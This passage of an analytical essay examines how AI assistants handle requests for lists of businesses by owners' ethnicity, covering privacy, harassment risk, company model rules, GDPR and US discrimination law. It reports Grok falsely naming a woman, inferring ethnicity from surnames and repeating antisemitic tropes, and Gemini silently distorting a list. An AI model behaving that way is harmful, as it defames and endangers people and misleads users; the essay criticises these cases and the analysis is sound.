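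Ignoring ethnicity fits the user's request. The main objection is that it isn't neutral in practice, because an assistant that favors firms with many reviews may pass on the effects of past discrimination.

However, a provider can reduce the advantage of popular firms without classifying anyone. The assistant could rotate among restaurants that suit the request about equally well, instead of always naming the most reviewed ones. In the audit of five American cities, more than nine in ten restaurants never appeared, so there should be plenty of suitable ones. Auditors could then check whether Black-owned restaurants still appeared less often than comparable ones.

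This is probably the best default. If Black-owned restaurants have fewer reviews because of past discrimination, though, rotation will only partly offset that, and people who think assistants have a duty to repair such disadvantages will want more. But users who share that aim can ask for Black-owned restaurants, and the assistant can then help them without making the choice for everyone else.

### Stating a living person's ethnicity

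When an assistant lists Latina founders, it makes a claim about each founder's ethnicity. The argument for allowing such claims without the founder's own statement is that ethnicity is often public knowledge. Newspapers report it, and community directories depend on it. An assistant that ignores these sources will omit founders who would be happy to appear but have never said online that they are Latina.

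The case against listing people by ethnic group is that people have the best claim to say what their own ethnicity is, and others often get it wrong. A list also lets strangers find people by their ethnicity. A founder whose colleagues all know he is Jewish may still not want to turn up in a stranger's search for Jewish founders.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave an extreme example of guessing in July 2025. According to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI Chatbot Grok Facing Scrutiny After Slew of Posts Promoting Antisemitic Tropes*, Grok falsely identified a woman in a military uniform as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of White children in floods in Texas. PolitiFact also records Grok's comment that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Grok put the wrong name to a picture, inferred an ethnicity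 from the name, and drew a political conclusion from the ethnicity. It later called the identification an "honest error", but it had already publicly attached a hateful statement to a name.

Requiring self-identification in every case would go too far, because it would bar an assistant from repeating what a careful biography says about a well-known executive's ethnicity. A workable compromise is to accept a reliable published source but attribute the claim to it. Users can judge the evidence if the assistant writes "A profile in the local newspaper describes her as Cuban American", but not if it writes only "she is Latina". The assistant should never add someone to a list because of a surname or a photograph. For private people, such as the owner of a corner shop, it should require the owner's own statement, because they are less able to correct an error and have more to lose if someone targets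 them.

### Boycotts and harassment

A list of Jewish-owned restaurants can help customers support them after an antisemitic attack, but it can also help someone choose the next target. In April 1933, Nazi stormtroopers stood outside Jewish-owned shops across Germany and told customers to stay away, which required knowing which shops Jews owned.

In early 2024, activists in Australia published personal details of hundreds of Jewish writers, artists and academics who had belonged to a private WhatsApp group. Some of the people listed reported threats. Later that year, the Australian parliament made it a crime to publish personal details in a menacing or harassing way. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the publisher targets people because of a characteristic such as race or religion.

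Neither case involved an AI assistant, and there seems to be no documented case of someone using an assistant's list of businesses to organize a boycott or harassment. Grok's answers about Hollywood are the best-documented misuse of ethnic information by an assistant. They came days after Musk announced on July 4, 2025 that xAI had significantly improved the chatbot.

The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that after Grok complained about ideology in films, a user asked whether there was "a particular group that runs Hollywood that injects these subversive themes". Grok replied that "Jewish executives have historically founded and still dominate leadership in major studios", giving Warner Bros., Paramount and Disney as examples. Jewish News' *Musk’s AI repeats antisemitic trope that Jews ‘control Hollywood’* quotes the same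 answer. The Hill quotes a similar one, in which Grok called Hollywood's founders and many of its current executives "disproportionately Jewish".

The reports therefore agree that Grok made the statement. But the answers they quote name studios, not individual executives, so they don't show that Grok produced a list of Jewish executives. Part of the statement is also false, because Walt and Roy Disney were not Jewish, though the Warner brothers were. The quoted answer includes no count of current executives to support the word "dominate". Even a correct count wouldn't show that executives' ethnicity determines what is in the films, which was the user's question.

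This answer differs from an ordinary list largely because the user's question assumed that a group was doing something sinister. A good assistant would have rejected that assumption before giving any names. By contrast, "Which Hollywood studios had Jewish founders?" has a factual answer, which a book celebrating Jewish immigrants in film might include.

Comparing a group's share of prominent positions with its share of the population can serve hostile purposes as well as fairness audits. *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed* (Zahn, 2025) quotes Grok's reply to a question about whether anyone controls the government. The reply said that one group was overrepresented "way beyond their 2% population share" among Hollywood executives, Wall Street chief executives and Joe Biden's cabinet. Grok used these numbers to imply a conspiracy, although they aren't enough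 to determine whether a difference reflects discrimination, history, geography or chance.

A provider's instructions can quickly change how a model handles such questions. In June 2025, Grok described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic, according to eWeek. In early July, xAI made several changes to Grok's standing instructions. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. xAI said it was removing the offending posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it.

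For a simple request, much depends on what the list adds to information already easy to find. If 20 restaurants advertise that they are Black-owned, a list of them is useful to customers and tells a harasser little new. If an assistant works out the ethnicity of 20 owners who have kept it private, it creates a tool harassers could use that didn't exist before. A business address is also very different from a founder's home address, which no customer needs.

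An assistant should also refuse a request for Jewish-owned shops if the user says they want shops "to avoid" or "to teach a lesson", even if it would give the same list to someone looking for a kosher bakery. This won't stop users who hide their motive, but asking everyone to justify such a request would burden many honest users, and dishonest ones could lie.

### The AI companies' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public set of detailed rules, with worked examples, for how its models should behave. Its fairness rule says that a model helping someone make a decision shouldn't show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", and gives an age restriction as an example of an exception. The rule doesn't settle whether a user's request for Black-owned firms also qualifies as an exception, but it probably does, because the model is applying the user's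 condition and not a preference of its own. The rule also requires the same standards in similar situations, which favors treating requests for Black-owned and White-owned firms alike. Ethnic quotas on default lists would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

Several other examples in the document come close to the subject:

| Request | What OpenAI wants the model to do | Bearing on ethnic lists |
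|---|---|---|
| Real estate agents in Plano, Texas | List them with contact details | Listing people who publicly offer a service is acceptable |
| All of a company's employees, with home addresses and card numbers | Refuse the private details and suggest another way to make contact | A list of founders should leave out private details |
| A roommate ad that says "no white people" | Write the ad without the exclusion | The protection covers White people too |
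| Average test scores by ethnicity | Give the figures | Facts about ethnic groups are not off limits |

The privacy rule forbids models from supplying private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online", though what counts as private depends partly on context. A restaurant owner's ethnicity would probably count if it came from a leaked membership list, but probably not if the restaurant itself displayed a "Black-owned" sign.

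OpenAI makes an exception for material that the user supplies, so a model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. The exception doesn't allow the model to infer missing sensitive details. The model would therefore be allowed to sort a user's list of founders by an existing ethnicity column, but not to fill in an empty one.

If a user's purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions, but it should refuse to help with a stated illegal purpose. For example, it should not list Jewish-owned shops for a user who says they want to vandalize them. The case is harder if the user only wants to avoid those shops, because choosing where to shop is generally legal. But OpenAI also says it won't allow people to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which could cover an organized boycott based on ethnicity.

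Those examples come from the October 2025 version. A year later, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. They ask models to follow what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect people's ability to decide for themselves, and show care. The revision also contains guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

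In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that OpenAI now gives more weight to the exposure of private personal information and to lawbreaking when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. By his account, models should use context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. An assistant that remembers a user is Black should therefore be slow to conclude that the user wants Black-owned restaurants.

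Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have, contains seven absolute prohibitions on matters such as weapons of mass destruction. None of them concerns ethnic lists. For most other requests, Claude has to weigh values that include access to information, privacy, equal treatment of individuals and protection of vulnerable groups. The constitution doesn't rank these values, so two careful readers could reach different conclusions about a list of Jewish-owned shops.

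Anthropic's guidance for Claude does give some help with ordinary requests. Claude should consider how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the information is already freely available. Anthropic doesn't regard refusal as automatically safe, and it warns against judging a request harmful because of "superficial features", which presumably include the word "Black". Claude also shouldn't provide a weaker version of what the user asked for without saying so. Gemini's list of White Americans that included Martin Luther King Jr. would be a problem under that standard, even if the aim was to avoid offense.

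Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests. This suggests that Claude needs a better reason to balance a list by ethnicity when the user hasn't asked for it than to follow a user's instruction to include only Black-owned firms. Claude should also avoid expressing more confidence than it has, which would rule out presenting a guess about a founder's ethnicity as fact.

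Google's guidelines for the Gemini app prohibit output that advocates discrimination against people because of a legally protected characteristic. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also bars users from harassing people or using personal data without legally required consent. These rules wouldn't normally prevent a search for Black-owned restaurants. More general principles cover harder cases, such as owners who haven't said how they identify and requests for White-owned firms.

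### Data protection and discrimination law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". If a founder writes "Latina-owned" on her company's website, the second exception would probably apply, but it would not cover a stranger's guess about her ethnicity. In practice, the law comes close to requiring self-identification, although journalism can qualify for separate exemptions.

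In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that led an ethics commission to publish the names of officials' partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. A surname alone presumably isn't sensitive data, but the same reasoning could apply to an assistant that uses surnames to compile a list of Jewish founders.

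The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a company's name and address are usually outside it. But "Black-owned" describes the owner, and the owner of a small restaurant is often easy to identify. The law exempts purely personal activities, which should cover someone choosing where to have dinner, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant. That company must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and people can demand that it correct errors. It is much less clear how these duties apply to a list that a model writes afresh for each user, and the regulation has no specific rule for it.

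The United States has no equivalent federal law. California law treats ethnic origin as sensitive personal information but excludes publicly available information. That exclusion would cover much of what an assistant finds on business websites.

American discrimination law is more concerned with how someone uses a list. The Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that offered $20,000 grants to businesses at least 51 percent owned by Black women. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued under Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts.

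In June 2024, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the contest probably broke the law and ordered the fund to suspend it. The contest involved a contract because entrants gave the fund certain rights, such as permission to use their names and images for publicity, in return for a chance to win. The majority rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the contest as speech. The two sides settled that September, and the fund closed the contest for good, so there was no final judgment.

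An assistant that lists ten Black-owned restaurants does not make a contract with them or deny one to anyone else, so the ruling gives it no reason to refuse the request. The ruling could matter more when an assistant acts on the list. If a company tells an AI agent to buy only from Black-owned suppliers, the agent's purchases are contracts made by the company, and a rejected supplier could sue under Section 1981.

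In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives the example of an unnamed model that refused to produce images celebrating White people's achievements but complied for other races, much as Gemini did in Fox's test.

The order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of ideological bias. It says developers should not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. A model that listed Black-owned firms on request would seem to comply, while one that balanced every default list by ethnicity without telling the user might not. A model that accepted requests for Black-owned firms but refused the same request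 for White-owned ones would also risk violating the order. The order doesn't apply to assistants the public uses, but a company that sells to both agencies and consumers may prefer to train one model for both.
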